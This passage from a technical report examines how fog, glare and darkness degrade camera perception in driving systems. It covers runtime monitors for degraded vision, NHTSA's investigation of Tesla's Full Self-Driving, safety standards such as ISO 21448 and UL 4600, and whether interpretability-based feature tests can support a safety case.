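where m is the average brightness nearby, s is the local contrast and c is a small constant. Suppose an edge differs from its surroundings by 0.1 and the local contrast is also 0.1. With c at 0.01, the output is 0.91 in clear air and still 0.80 when fog leaves 41% of the contrast. The next layer then needs almost no adjustment.

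The front-end also amplifies noise. When fog leaves only 5% of the contrast, the edge gives an output of 0.33, but noise of 2 grey levels out of 255 in an empty patch gives about 0.44. Raising c suppresses the noise but restores less of the edge. Neither RoCA nor navdream included such a front-end. A fair test would need the noise of real night images, such as those in ACDC or Dark Zurich.

Adaptation gave the largest improvement in RoCA's tests, but fine-tuning for new conditions took about five hours on two data-centre processors, so a car could not do it while driving into a fog bank. Mint's quick adjustments to CLIP are closer to what a car would need, although Bao and colleagues tested them on image classification, not driving. When RoCA adapts without human paths, it also depends on the network's own guesses, as Mint does. If blur makes a scene's activations resemble those of an empty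 road, RoCA's codebook will return paths for an empty road, and the planner will learn from them.

Another option is to keep RoCA's codebook running in the car and use its blended path directly. On clear images, this reduced SparseDrive-S's collision rate from 0.14% to 0.09%, but raised the computing time per frame from 133 to 167 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. At 100 km/h, the extra time adds just under 1 m to the stopping distance, much less than a missed frame or two would add.

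None of these remedies can help the car detect a pedestrian its camera did not record, so in those conditions the car can only use another sensor or slow down.

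## How a car can tell that its cameras no longer see well enough

A car whose cameras cannot see far enough can slow down, rely on another sensor or hand control to its driver, but only if it detects the problem. A *runtime monitor* is a component that checks, while the car is driving, whether the perception system's output is still reliable.

### Degraded, unfamiliar or wrong

A monitor may check whether the image is degraded, whether it is unlike the training data, or whether the perception output is wrong. The results of these checks can differ, as in the following hypothetical situations, where the training data includes fog but no horse-drawn carriages.

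| Situation | Image degraded? | Unlike training data? | Output wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog, every road user detected | Yes | No | No |
| Thick fog hides a pedestrian | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clear day, detector misses a cyclist | No | No | Yes |
| Clear day, carriage correctly avoided | No | Yes | No |

A car most needs to detect when its vision system's output is wrong. It has no correct labels to check against while driving, so it can only look for signs of error, such as low confidence or disagreement between sensors.

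When thick fog hides a pedestrian, even those signs may be missing. The detector can confidently report "no pedestrian", which is reasonable given an image that looks grey and empty. A monitor that measures the fog can still warn that a pedestrian 80 m away would be invisible, because the measurement doesn't depend on whether anyone is there. In the light fog, however, the same monitor might raise an alarm even though the detector is working well.

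### Measuring the image

Lane markings offer a simple way to estimate visibility. By Koschmieder's law, fog multiplies the difference in brightness between paint and asphalt by exp(−β·d). If the camera measures this difference as C₁ at distance d₁ and C₂ at a greater distance d₂, then

β = ln(C₁/C₂) / (d₂ − d₁)

If the difference is 0.33 of the brightness range at 20 m and 0.134 at 50 m, then β is about 0.03 per metre and the visibility is about 100 m. The paint's contrast in clear air cancels out, so the monitor does not need it as an input.

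This works only if the near and far markings are equally bright. If the paint at 50 m is worn and has only 70% of the contrast of the paint at 20 m, the formula gives a visibility of about 250 m even in perfectly clear air. On a road without markings, the monitor needs other edges at known distances.

Other checks need less computation. A large patch of saturated pixels suggests glare, and a long exposure with high gain suggests darkness. The monitor can calculate motion blur from the exposure time and the car's rate of turn, without analyzing the image. None of these checks measures how the degraded image affects the network, so a driving model with robust features would get the same warning as one with fragile features.

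### Confidence

Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities, which a monitor can read as confidence. With two possible answers whose scores are s₁ and s₂, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

A network's confidence in an answer depends on the gap between that answer's score and the others. If "pedestrian" scores 4 and "post" scores 1, its confidence in "pedestrian" is 95%. Fog that halves both scores lowers this to 82%, although the answer is still right. If blur instead changes the scores to 1 and 5, the network wrongly answers "post" with 98% confidence. Any damage that widens the gap in favour of a wrong answer raises the network's confidence in that answer.

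Detectors pose a further problem because the monitor gets no confidence score for an object the detector does not report. Suppose a detector reports two cars at 0.95 and 0.90 and a pedestrian at 0.40, for an average confidence of 0.75. Fog lowers the cars' scores to 0.93 and 0.87 and the pedestrian's score to below the reporting threshold. The average rises to 0.90, even though the detector now misses the pedestrian.

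The confidence of vision-language models such as CLIP can also be misleading. CLIP multiplies the similarities between an image and the written descriptions by about 100 before turning them into probabilities. Similarities of 0.30 for "pedestrian" and 0.25 for "post" give 99% confidence in "pedestrian". If corruption crowds the embeddings together and changes the two values to 0.27 and 0.26, confidence falls to 73% but the answer is still right. If fog happens to shift the image's embedding toward the description of a post, the values might become 0.26 and 0.30, and CLIP would be 98% confident in the wrong answer. A model that answers in words can also give a confidence level, but it computes this from the same damaged features.

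A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Suppose a model calibrated on clear images averages 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on them, but 85% confidence and 60% accuracy in fog. A monitor that raises an alarm when average confidence falls below 80% would not raise one in fog, although the error rate has quadrupled from 10% to 40%.

Confidence could still be useful in that fog if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. As with the pedestrian feature in fog A, the threshold may be wrong while the ranking is intact. Developers should therefore report, at each severity, the gap between confidence and accuracy as well as the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

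### Unfamiliar activations

To test whether an image is unlike the training data, a monitor can compare its activations with those of the training images. A common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance* D, where

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations for the new image, μ is the average over the training images, and Σ is a table of how the activations vary together. The formula measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction.

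Suppose a layer has two unrelated units with standard deviations of 1 and 4. An image that is 3 above average in the first unit and average in the second has a distance of 3, while an image that is average in the first and 4 above average in the second has a distance of 1. Developers can set the alarm at the distance that 1% of held-out clear images exceed, so that about 1% of similar clear images cause a false alarm.

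Fog can reduce the distance between activations and their training average. If it pulls all activations halfway towards that average, every distance halves, and a street looks more typical in fog than in clear weather. The car could instead measure the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, but this won't reveal the problem if the autoencoder reconstructs foggy activations well.

Other monitors record only which units are active. The developer chooses some units in a late layer and stores their on-off pattern for every pedestrian in the training data that the network classified correctly. When the car detects a pedestrian, the monitor raises an alarm if the new pattern differs from every stored pattern by more than a set number of units.

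For example, if the stored pattern for five units is 11010 and the monitor permits one difference, it accepts 10010 and rejects 00011. Permitting more differences reduces false alarms, but the monitor then accepts many more patterns. With 40 units and two permitted differences, it accepts 821 patterns for each stored one.

If the units are interpretable, the alarm can include a reason, such as "head and torso active, legs inactive". But on-off patterns don't show how strongly each unit is active. Fog A halved every activation, so every unit above zero would stay above zero and the monitor would detect no change. A missed pedestrian may also produce the same pattern as an ordinary empty road.

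### Rules that people can read

A *fuzzy* monitor combines named conditions, each of which can be partly true. For example, "visibility is low" might be fully true below 50 m, fully false above 150 m and change evenly in between, which makes it 0.7 true at 80 m. The truth of "speed is high" might rise evenly from 0 at 50 km/h to 1 at 100 km/h, which makes it 0.8 true at 90 km/h.

A fuzzy-logic rule might be "if visibility is low and speed is high, risk is high". Fuzzy logic usually computes "and" as the smaller of the two conditions' values, so if that value is 0.7, the risk is 0.7. If another rule gives a risk of 0.4 because the sun is in the frame, the monitor uses the larger risk, 0.7, and can report low visibility at high speed as the reason.

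An engineer can read and correct such rules more easily than a distance computed over 768 activations. Gradual conditions also stop the alarm from switching on and off when visibility hovers around a fixed limit. However, the rules cover only conditions that someone thought of, and they depend on accurate measurements. If worn paint makes the visibility estimate wrong, the risk estimate will be wrong too, and the stated reason will make the error sound convincing.

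### Misses and false alarms

Because poor visibility is rare, a monitor can detect nearly all of it and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a car drives for 100 hours, 2 of them in poor visibility, and the monitor checks visibility once a minute. It makes 120 checks in poor visibility and 5,880 in good visibility. Even if it detects all 120 cases of poor visibility, most of its alarms will be false once it wrongly flags more than 120 of the other checks, or about 2% of them.

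| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Poor-visibility minutes detected | 95% | 80% |
| False alarms in good minutes | 5% | 0.5% |
| Poor-visibility minutes missed | 6 of 120 | 24 of 120 |
| False alarms | 294 | 29 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 28% | 77% |

The sensitive setting misses little, but drivers would probably learn to ignore its warnings. They would find warnings from the strict setting easier to believe, although it misses four times as much.

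Monitors often wait for several bad frames in a row before raising an alarm. At ten frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would otherwise produce 36 false alarms an hour. Waiting for five frames removes nearly all alarms caused by random noise, but not those with a lasting cause, such as worn paint or a smear on the lens. It also adds half a second of delay, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 m.

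### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must always supervise it. It relies only on cameras to detect the road and other road users. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it also introduced a runtime monitor, which regulators call its degradation detection system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating since 2024 whether FSD copes with poor visibility.

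NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which FSD had been engaged in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) defined the problem broadly, as a failure of the system's controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. The agency sent Tesla its first questions on 5 November and gave it more time to answer some of them, according to *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE24031-01* (2024).

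On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek (2026) calls this the last investigative stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a now narrower alleged defect, in which the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The table gives NHTSA's counts.

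| | Opening, October 2024 | Upgrade, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Injury incidents | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |

The later count has two injury incidents but only one injured person, perhaps because NHTSA included the fatal crash among the injury incidents.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions with missing or late alerts. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the monitor and the perception system had both failed.

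Tesla began to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, but not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In the notice that opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". It also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

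Nine crashes are too few, and the information about them too incomplete, to show how dangerous FSD is in fog. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The published documents also don't give the distance that FSD has driven in poor visibility, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. The documents are better evidence about the monitor, because they include repeated cases in which it gave no useful warning.

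### What the regulator asked in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for performance counts for two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", including correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also asked for the alarm thresholds and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. With those figures, outsiders could draw up a table like the one above for a monitor in use on public roads.

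NHTSA also asks Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. A quieter alert might make sense if there were many false alarms, but a driver who is looking away from the screen may not notice it.

The request defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. According to the request, headlights may clear ordinary darkness, wipers may clear general rain, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. The investigation therefore covers fog, dust and severe glare, but provides little information about darkness alone and none about motion blur.

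Tesla had until 12 August to reply. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These included answers about driver alerts, false braking and individual crashes. The error counts and the reasons for the quieter alert were still due in August.

NHTSA does not appear to have published any of Tesla's replies, and Tesla can ask the agency to keep parts of them confidential. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (October 2026) lists no recall or closure in this case.

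The public documents do not show whether any internal features failed in the crashes, or which ones. If glare saturated the pixels that showed a car, the features had nothing to respond to. If the car was still visible in the image, a feature may have stopped responding, or the tracker may have dropped a correct detection. To separate these causes, investigators would need to run the same version of the network on the original images. NHTSA asks for video, vehicle logs and the monitor's logic, but not for the network's activations.

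### Cameras alone or added sensors

Tesla defends its use of cameras by pointing to better use of the light they collect and to learning from a very large fleet. According to NHTSA, the company said on an earnings call in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" capability was a breakthrough that eliminates degradation from glare. The July request quotes other public claims. Tesla wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange situation, however rare. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that it "can operate in all conditions".

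Both arguments have some merit when the information is still in the image. Ordinary image processing can discard brightness differences the sensor recorded, and a network that reads the sensor's values more directly could use them. Training on a large fleet's data could make foggy scenes familiar. But neither method can recover the structure inside a saturated patch or a pedestrian whose contrast is below the noise. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of photon counting, its test results, and the hardware and software versions that use it. Until those are public, outsiders can't check whether photon counting eliminates the effect of glare.

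People who favour cameras alone also argue that sensors can disagree. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 20% of obstacles and a radar misses 10%, that the camera gives a false alarm in 1% of cases and the radar in 3%, and that these errors are independent. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses only 2% of obstacles, but it brakes without reason in about 4% of cases. A car that brakes only when both report one almost never brakes without reason, but it misses 28% of obstacles. The concern is reasonable, because a simple radar can report a bridge or a metal plate in the road as an obstacle.

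Car radars use waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so fog barely scatters them. Because they supply their own signal, they also work in darkness and glare. They measure an object's approach speed directly from the change in frequency, whereas a camera has to infer it from several frames. One way to handle disagreement between sensors is to use a network such as CAFuser, which adjusts how it combines them according to the weather.

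Lidar also works in the dark and measures distance precisely, but fog affects it much more than it affects radar. Lidar wavelengths are about a thousandth of a millimetre, smaller than the fog droplets, and each pulse crosses the fog twice. When visibility is 100 m, an object 50 m away returns only about 5% as much light as in clear air.

A car can also check its cameras against a second type of sensor. If radar tracks a vehicle 70 m ahead and the cameras show an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before determining which. This check could have helped in the crashes in which FSD lost or never detected the vehicle ahead, since radar usually detects moving vehicles well. It might have helped less with the pedestrian, who would reflect a much weaker radar signal.

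Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" during the first stage of the investigation. NHTSA calls it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the tests and messages behind it. The document does not appear to be public. Its title might describe Tesla's findings, a proposal or a claim that Tesla's engineers rejected, so the title is weak evidence for radar while the contents are unknown.

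### Time to take over

A useful warning must arrive while the driver can still act on it. Suppose a car enters a fog bank at 100 km/h, and the fog limits its detection range to 60 m. If the car warns the driver when it detects a stationary obstacle, the driver has 2.2 seconds before impact. A driver who has to look up, understand the scene and find the brake may well need 5 seconds.

The car should therefore warn the driver when it detects fog, without waiting for an obstacle to appear. Even then, if the monitor needs half a second to confirm the fog and the driver takes another 5 seconds to respond, the car travels about 150 m into the fog at full speed. NHTSA asks Tesla for the length of each part of this delay: from the first sight of an obscured area to its recognition, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to when FSD switches off.

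The driver's response time depends on how attentive they are. Tesla's manuals require drivers to stay attentive with their hands on the wheel. But Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, raised concerns in an email to Tesla about a planned function that might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. Tesla monitors drivers mainly with a cabin camera. According to Digital Trends, the manual warns that this monitoring does not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers often wear sunglasses in low sun, so the car may be least able to check their attention when glare also affects its outward cameras.

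Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began to release in November 2026, extends attention monitoring to more drivers with hats and sunglasses but makes it less strict in the faster driving profiles, according to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* adds that the version includes a quiet mode with fewer visual and audible notifications. The article does not report whether this mode affects visibility warnings.

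### Slowing down without waiting for the driver

The car can also slow itself down. In the example above, it could start braking at 3 m/s² as soon as the monitor confirms the fog. It would then slow to 73 km/h, the highest safe speed for a 60 m detection range on a dry road. This would take until about 74 m into the fog bank, half the distance the car would cover at full speed before the driver responded. The car would still be too fast for those 74 m, so an earlier warning from a map service or a car ahead would help.

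An adaptive safety limit would recalculate this speed continuously. It has to use grip as well as visibility, since the same 60 m range allows only 60 km/h on a wet road. It should also account for the monitor's uncertainty. If the detection range could be anywhere between 40 m and 80 m, the cautious limit on a dry road is 56 km/h, the limit for 40 m.

According to Sözcü, Tesla claims that version 15 of FSD adapts the car's speed better to bad weather. A tester could check this by recording the car's speed at known visibilities and comparing it with the distance at which FSD detects a stationary car.

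Slowing down also carries risk, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. NHTSA asks Tesla how it reduced false braking in poor visibility and what it gave up to do so. But a false alarm is much less disruptive if the car slows gently than if it demands that the driver take over. The sensitive monitor in the earlier example raised 294 one-minute false alarms in 100 hours. If the car slowed from 100 to 90 km/h during each one, the 100 hours of driving would take about half an hour longer. A car could therefore slow gently when the sensitive setting raises an alarm and call the driver only when the strict one does.

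## Whether feature tests can support a safety case

Slowing down in fog lowers the risk, but the manufacturer still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does this with a *safety case*, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

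For perception, the argument needs claims precise enough to test. In the earlier example of fog with 100 m visibility, one claim might be that a car travelling at up to 73 km/h on a dry road detects pedestrians while they are at least 60 m away, with at most one miss in 160,000 encounters. The manufacturer would need similar claims for darkness and glare. It would also need evidence that the car detects when it leaves the conditions it can handle, and that the tests apply to the software version on the road. A test of a "pedestrian legs" feature could support part of one such claim.

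### What the main documents require

A camera can work exactly as designed and still fail to show a pedestrian in fog. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards of this kind, which arise from *functional insufficiencies*, meaning gaps in a system's specification or limits to its performance. The standard's examples include a function that cannot perceive its environment correctly and an algorithm that is not robust to varied sensor input or environmental conditions. It lists weather among the possible causes of hazardous events. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as broken hardware and software bugs.

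Developers who follow ISO 21448 look for *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or thick fog, that could make an insufficiency in the system hazardous. If the car's response is unacceptable, they can change the system, restrict its use or make it hand over control. They test known hazardous scenarios, estimate the risk from unknown ones, and keep monitoring the system after the car goes on sale. The analysis can include the optical properties of the windscreen, which may have affected ACDC's fog images.

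ISO lists the first edition, from June 2022, as current. ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue* shows a second edition at an early stage of preparation.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends both earlier documents to AI. It explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee a low risk, so it offers principles for building an assurance argument for each project. Its topics include the range of inputs an AI system must handle, the choice between virtual and physical tests, and the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments. For a camera, the range of inputs would include weather and light. The first edition was published in December 2024, and ISO has listed it as due for revision (stage 90.92) since 10 February 2026.

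The third and latest edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (March 2023), applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't cover a system that the driver must supervise, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving. According to the scope reproduced by GlobalSpec, the standard requires a safety case that accounts for the operational design domain (ODD), misleading sensor data, biased training data and inaccurate simulations, but its requirements, though necessary, may not be sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

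UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, gives examples of questions a safety case should answer, such as what happens when mud covers a sensor and whether the vehicle adjusts its driving to hazardous weather. The answers should include the evidence for each response and the remaining risk. A US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require a safety case for autonomous trucks that cross state lines.

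The published scopes and contents of these three documents do not specifically mention evidence about internal features. A manufacturer could still offer such evidence, because ISO/PAS 8800 lets each project make its own safety argument and UL 4600 does not require a particular technology. Outsiders might never see it, because UL 4600 does not require developers to publish the technical content of a safety case, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*.

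Sparse autoencoders pose a particular difficulty because they are themselves AI tools. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on how far developers can trust their software tools, but it gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI, according to the scope in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*.

### An official test in darkness

In April 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. Some of its pedestrian tests take place in near-total darkness, with at most 0.2 lux of ambient light and the car's headlamps on. The car must brake in time to avoid touching a dummy. The rule as issued gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, so its requirements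 and deadline may change.

These tests measure only behaviour. A car can pass whether its network recognises the dummy by its legs, its outline or the way it reflects the headlamps. A car whose network relies on the reflection might pass and still miss a person in a dark coat. The tests also don't cover fog.

### From a feature to a claim of safety

A safety argument based on a pedestrian feature would need five premises:

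1. The feature tracks pedestrians in clear images.
2. It still does so throughout the ODD.
3. The driving output depends on it.
4. The test images represent the road.
5. The tool that reads the feature stays accurate when the images get worse.

The conclusion would be that perception is acceptably safe.

The premise that the feature tracks pedestrians in clear images is probably the easiest to establish. The feature may respond to crossings or pavements instead of people, as with the deliberately wrong probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. Engineers can check this by removing a person from a scene, or adding one to an empty road, and seeing whether the feature's response falls or rises accordingly.

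**Working throughout the ODD.** There are too many combinations of conditions to test. Five levels each of fog, light, rain, glare and motion blur make 3,125 combinations, and testing 1,000 scenes in each would require more than 3 million tests. If the feature weakens steadily as conditions get worse, engineers could test a few levels and infer the rest, but no published study appears to have checked this in a driving model. The manufacturer could also exclude thick fog from the ODD, but the car would then have to recognise thick fog reliably.

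Losing a feature may not affect the driving output. If the planner can also recognise pedestrians by their heads and torsos, it may brake without the legs feature. This backup makes the car safer but the feature test less informative, because losing the feature no longer implies a missed pedestrian. Gagvani and colleagues also found that a feature's response only weakly predicted its effect on braking. Engineers could instead make the safety claim about all the pedestrian features together and ablate them as a group, in both fog and clear air.

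Real drives can expose errors in simulated fog, but even a large set of drives may not include a child running into the road on a foggy night. Engineers can't deliberately include events that nobody has thought of, which is why ISO 21448 treats unknown scenarios separately.

In fog, a change in an SAE's output might come from the SAE rather than the driving model. Engineers can address this well by measuring the faithfulness gap, repeating the test with other dictionaries and treating the conditions in which the SAE fails as untested. However, this limits the claim to the conditions in which the SAE works.

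If an assessor is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and the doubts about them are independent, the probability that all five are true is only 59%.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they describe how a feature usually behaves, while safety depends on how often the whole system fails. A detector based on the earlier pedestrian feature missed 7% of pedestrian patches in clear air despite an AUROC of 0.98. The car might still hit people even if its planner depended on that feature and engineers read it perfectly on representative images. The argument also doesn't cover hazards without a tested feature, such as a fallen tree.

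### What 1,000 scenes without a failure show

If a system fails in a share p of scenes, the probability that it passes n independent scenes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

| Independent scenes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
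|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 480,000 | 0.0006%, or 1 in 160,000 |

With no failures in 1,000 scenes, the bound is about 0.3%, or one failure in 330. A single failure would raise it to 0.47%. If the scenes came from 40 drives of 25 scenes each, and the correlation within a drive was 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 290 independent scenes, and the bound with no failures would be about 1%. If only 50 independent scenes were foggy, the bound for fog with no failures would be 5.8%, however well the car did in clear weather.

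The rate a road vehicle needs is far lower. In the United States, a little over one person dies in road crashes for every 100 million miles (160 million km) of driving. Suppose a car must react to a pedestrian once every 10 km, and only one miss in 100 is fatal, because the car usually detects the person a moment later or the person gets out of the way. To match the overall death rate, the car could then miss at most one pedestrian in 160,000, and it could have no other fatal crashes.

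To support that rate at 95% confidence, the car would need 480,000 independent encounters without a miss, or about 4.8 million km of driving. If 2% of driving takes place in fog and pedestrians are equally common there, testing the same rate in fog alone would take 240 million km of driving in all conditions. A major software update could mean starting again.

### What evidence from inside would have to add

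A pass-or-fail test gives the same result for a pedestrian the car detects easily and one it barely detects. An activation also shows how close the detector came to missing the person. Suppose activations on pedestrians follow a bell curve with an average 4.37 standard deviations above the detection threshold. The detector would then miss one pedestrian in 160,000, but 1,000 scenes would be enough to estimate the average and standard deviation fairly well.

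The weakness is the assumption that the bell curve also describes very rare cases. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 carries a large umbrella that hides most of the body, and the detector misses half of these people. It would then miss one pedestrian in 2,000, which is 80 times the acceptable rate. A test with 1,000 pedestrians would have a 37% chance of including nobody with such an umbrella, in which case the activations would not reveal the problem.

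Engineers could also use features to concentrate tests where failures are likely. Suppose they could show that the detector never misses a pedestrian who activates the feature above a certain level, and that only one pedestrian in 1,000 falls below it. Passing 1,000 tests with low-activation pedestrians would bound the miss rate for that group at 0.3%. The bound for all pedestrians would be 0.3% of 0.1%, or 3 in a million, which is below the required rate of about 6 in a million.

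Almost all of that gain comes from assuming that the detector never misses a high-activation pedestrian. Engineers would again need hundreds of thousands of scenes to show by counting that such misses are rare enough, so they would have to support the claim with a proof about the network or a very well-tested explanation of how it works. They would also have to include pedestrians the detector missed when estimating how many fall below the activation level.

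Internal tests might also show whether two sensors fail independently. If a camera and a radar each pass 1,000 scenes, and their failures are independent, the product of the bounds on their failure rates is 9 in a million, close to the required rate. In a network that combines both sensors, engineers could remove the camera features and check whether the network still detects pedestrians by radar. If it did, that would support independence, but heavy rain or a blocked bumper might still impair both sensors.

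### Judging by behaviour alone

Some people would exclude internal evidence from a safety case altogether. A pedestrian's safety depends on whether the car stops, and engineers can measure that without agreeing on what a feature means. Feature labels could also create false confidence, because a manufacturer might present a few well-chosen features as proof that its network understands the road.

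Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced the basic results of SAE research on the language model Llama 3.1, but found that the effect of changing a feature depended heavily on the layer, the size of the change and the context. They also struggled to distinguish features with similar themes. They recommend focusing less on interpreting internal representations and more on reliably predicting and controlling outputs. Their experiments don't show how SAEs perform on road images, but the fragility they found is a reason to demand strong evidence before relying on a feature in a safety case.

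Judging by behaviour alone is difficult mainly because it requires so many scenes. Behavioural tests can cover common situations well, but few manufacturers could drive 240 million km in ordinary traffic for each version of their software to encounter enough fog. Simulation can provide enough scenes, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulation is. A count of failures also doesn't show why they occurred, which makes it harder to predict whether a repair will work elsewhere.

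### Finding causes and choosing tests

On a more moderate view, feature tests should guide engineers, while the safety case should rest on measured behaviour. For example, if a car misses a pedestrian in fog, the probes described earlier could help the manufacturer decide whether to add a sensor or retrain the network.

Features could also make failures easier to find. Suppose a car fails in one scene in 2,000. A test of 1,000 random scenes has a 39% chance of finding at least one failure. If engineers instead test 1,000 scenes in which the pedestrian features are unusually weak, and failures are ten times as common in those scenes, the chance rises to 99%.

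If engineers select test scenes because their features look abnormal, the failure rate in those scenes does not estimate the rate on the road unless the engineers correct for the selection. They also need to test some randomly chosen scenes, because the selection would miss any failure that leaves the features looking normal.

Motzkus and Bernhard's feature suppression fits this view, because they used an SAE to choose what to suppress but judged the result by the planner's driving score. Their experiment doesn't show that internal evidence finds more failures than an equally large behavioural test would.

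### Concepts as formal requirements

A more ambitious idea is to write safety requirements about the concepts inside a network. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a network that detects a head should also detect a person, because a head is part of a person. A monitor could flag violations of this rule without being given the correct answer.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed searching for images that break such rules, which they call *concept-based properties*. One of their rules is that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, then tested the idea in four steps:

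1. **Read the concepts.** Attach linear probes for "red" and "octagonal" to the network's layers. Each gives a number from 0 to 1.
2. **Score the rule.** Combine these numbers with the network's "stop sign" output, using fuzzy logic.
3. **Break the rule.** Use the network's gradients to find changes to the pixels that lower the score.
4. **Retrain.** Train the network on a mixture of the original and altered images.

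"A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, as in the earlier fuzzy monitor. In one common form of fuzzy logic, "if A then B" takes the larger of 1 − A and B. If the network gives "red" 0.9, "octagonal" 0.8 and "stop sign" 0.3, then "red and octagonal" is 0.8, and the rule "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" scores 0.3 because the network has recognised the colour and shape but not the sign.

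Dankworth and colleagues tested five networks on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. In one experiment, they added small coloured rectangles to the sign images so that the networks could learn to recognise the rectangle instead of the sign. The table gives the F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Network | Before retraining | Retrained on ordinary attacks | Retrained on rule-breaking images |
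|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Nearly all the improvement came from retraining on altered images of either kind. Retraining on rule-breaking images worked better for three networks, but only the vision transformer's gain was clearly larger than the variation between the five training runs. That network also became less robust to ordinary attacks, on which its F1 score was 0.676, compared with 0.885 after ordinary retraining. The study is useful evidence that engineers can test and train networks with such rules, but doing so has brought only a small advantage so far.

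None of the tests used fog, darkness or blur, and these rules have a basic problem in fog. If fog hides a stop sign enough that "red", "octagonal" and "stop sign" all fall to 0, the rule scores 1, its highest value, even though the car has missed the sign. Dankworth and colleagues note that a rule whose condition is never true gets a perfect score. They also warn that a network can satisfy a rule without using it to reach its answer.

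A requirement for fog therefore needs a condition that can still be checked when fog obscures the image. On the road, the condition could come from another sensor, as in "if radar detects an object in the car's path, slow down". In a test, it could come from the label of the original clear image, to which software then adds fog.

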